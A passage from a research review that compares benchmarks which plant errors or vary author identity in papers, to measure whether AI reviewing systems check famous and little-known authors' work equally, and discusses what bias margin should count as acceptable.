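Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, inserted 1,164 contradictions into 257 papers from five AI conferences. A model first mapped each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods. The team picked points in the network at different distances from a main claim and had a model rewrite the passage at each point to contradict the rest of the paper. Each altered copy contains one contradiction, and contradictions closer to a main claim count as more serious. Review systems found the more serious ones more often, which supports this severity scale.

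Another model, o3, judged whether each review had found the contradiction. In preliminary tests, it almost never credited a review with finding an error that wasn't there, but it missed about 13% of real detections. Some contradictions may be easier to find than natural mistakes, since human raters thought 34% of a sample of 50 didn't fit the surrounding sentences.

Zubeldia and colleagues inserted 357 errors into 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency, and ranged from subtle to blatant. They used an unaltered copy of each paper to measure false alarms. The best system found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. OpenReviewer, which Idahl and Ahmadi had trained to resemble human reviewers, found less than 3% in either field. OpenReviewer is a small and fairly old model, but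 the result shows that a model's agreement with human scores may reveal little about whether it checks a paper.

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some of them by deleting information. The best system found 71. All the systems missed the same seven errors, which were all deletions, such as removing a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Deletions could be especially useful for studying prestige bias, because a reviewer who trusts a famous laboratory may not ask for what is missing.

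None of these three benchmarks varies the author. Combining the two methods would give a measure of how carefully a model checks different authors' work:

scrutiny gap = errors found with a little-known author − errors found with a famous author

The benchmark needs to make the same subtraction for false alarms. Suppose a model finds 50% of errors when the author is little known and 40% when the author is famous. If false alarms are equally common for both, the model checks famous authors' papers less carefully. If it also raises more false alarms about little-known authors, it may just be more willing to criticise them. Alharbi found no gap in scrutiny, but the models detected only 12% of the errors under an ordinary prompt, which left little room for a gap to appear. Repeating the test with the stronger systems would be more informative.

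| Benchmark or audit | Papers | What varies | Human reviews of the altered papers | Main limits for measuring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMReviewBias, the code and data from *Justice in Judgment* | 252 ICLR 2025 submissions | University, gender, seniority, publication record | No | One field, no meta-review |
| Howell and colleagues | 10 published articles in three fields | University, gender, race | No | Few papers, one model |
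| Alharbi | 165 ICLR 2026 submissions | Author's status, figures, 145 errors | No | Invented low-status institutions, models with little variation in scores |
| Teo and colleagues | 257 AI conference papers | 1,164 contradictions | Not needed to score detection | Same author throughout |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 30 recent preprints in two fields | 357 errors | Not needed to score detection | Same author throughout |
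| Litvak | 10 psychology papers | 100 errors | Not needed to score detection | Same author throughout, no count of false alarms |

Inserting errors into papers can't replace the other measures, because it doesn't test judgments about novelty or importance. Favouritism may be harder to notice in those judgments, since nobody can prove the reviewer wrong.

### No gap, or a smaller gap than people show?

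Even a perfect measurement of bias needs a standard to compare it against. Howell and colleagues argue that a model should be compared with the sensitivity to status already found in human review, not with "idealized neutrality". The practical case for this is strong. If human reviewers show a gap of 0.4 points and a model shows 0.2, replacing some of the human reviews with the model's would make the process fairer. A conference that required a gap of zero would reject the model and keep the more biased human reviewers.

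But the human gap varies between studies. Huber and colleagues found a very large effect of a Nobel laureate's name, while Nielsen and colleagues found almost no effect of a university's, so almost any model would pass if compared with the first result and many would fail if compared with the second. The comparison also assumes that the model replaces human reviewers. If a conference adds an AI review to the human ones, it needs to know whether decisions become more or less biased. A model with a smaller gap than people could still make decisions more biased if area chairs trust it more than the human reviewers.

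A gap in human decisions may not be entirely bias either. Ibrahim and colleagues reasoned that if area chairs held authors from less prestigious institutions to a higher standard, those authors' papers should later do better than other papers with the same scores and the same decision. In 27 tests of citations, novelty and other outcomes, they found no reliable sign of this. Area chairs may have responded to real quality that the scores missed. They may also have used prestige as an accurate clue to quality, which this kind of test can't detect. Double-blind review is meant to prevent the use of prestige even when it is an accurate clue.

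When only the author line changes, the better target is a gap of zero, because the text is identical and a conference that hides names has already decided that identical texts deserve the same treatment. The human gap is still needed to judge whether using the model would improve on current practice. A benchmark should report both the model's own gap and the disparity difference, because a single pass mark would not show which standard the model had met.

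Zero bias is harder to define for topics and methods, because no one can change a paper's topic and leave the rest the same. Thelwall defines a model's topic bias by comparison with experts' scores, and calls it "perhaps a philosophical question" whether experts' lower scores for qualitative research are themselves a bias. It is hard to measure this kind of bias without comparing models to humans, but inserting errors into papers could at least show whether a model checks some kinds of research more carefully than others.

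No experiment can show that a gap is exactly zero, so the benchmark also needs a margin, fixed in advance, below which a gap is too small to matter. A model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within the margin, because an interval that merely includes zero could come from a study that was too small. Abdullah X used a margin of 0.10 standard deviations. At ICLR, the chance of acceptance rises from about 12% to 86% over one standard deviation of reviewer scores around the threshold. A shift of a tenth of that in a paper's average score would change its chance of acceptance by about 7 percentage points, so a conference would need a much smaller margin for its borderline papers.
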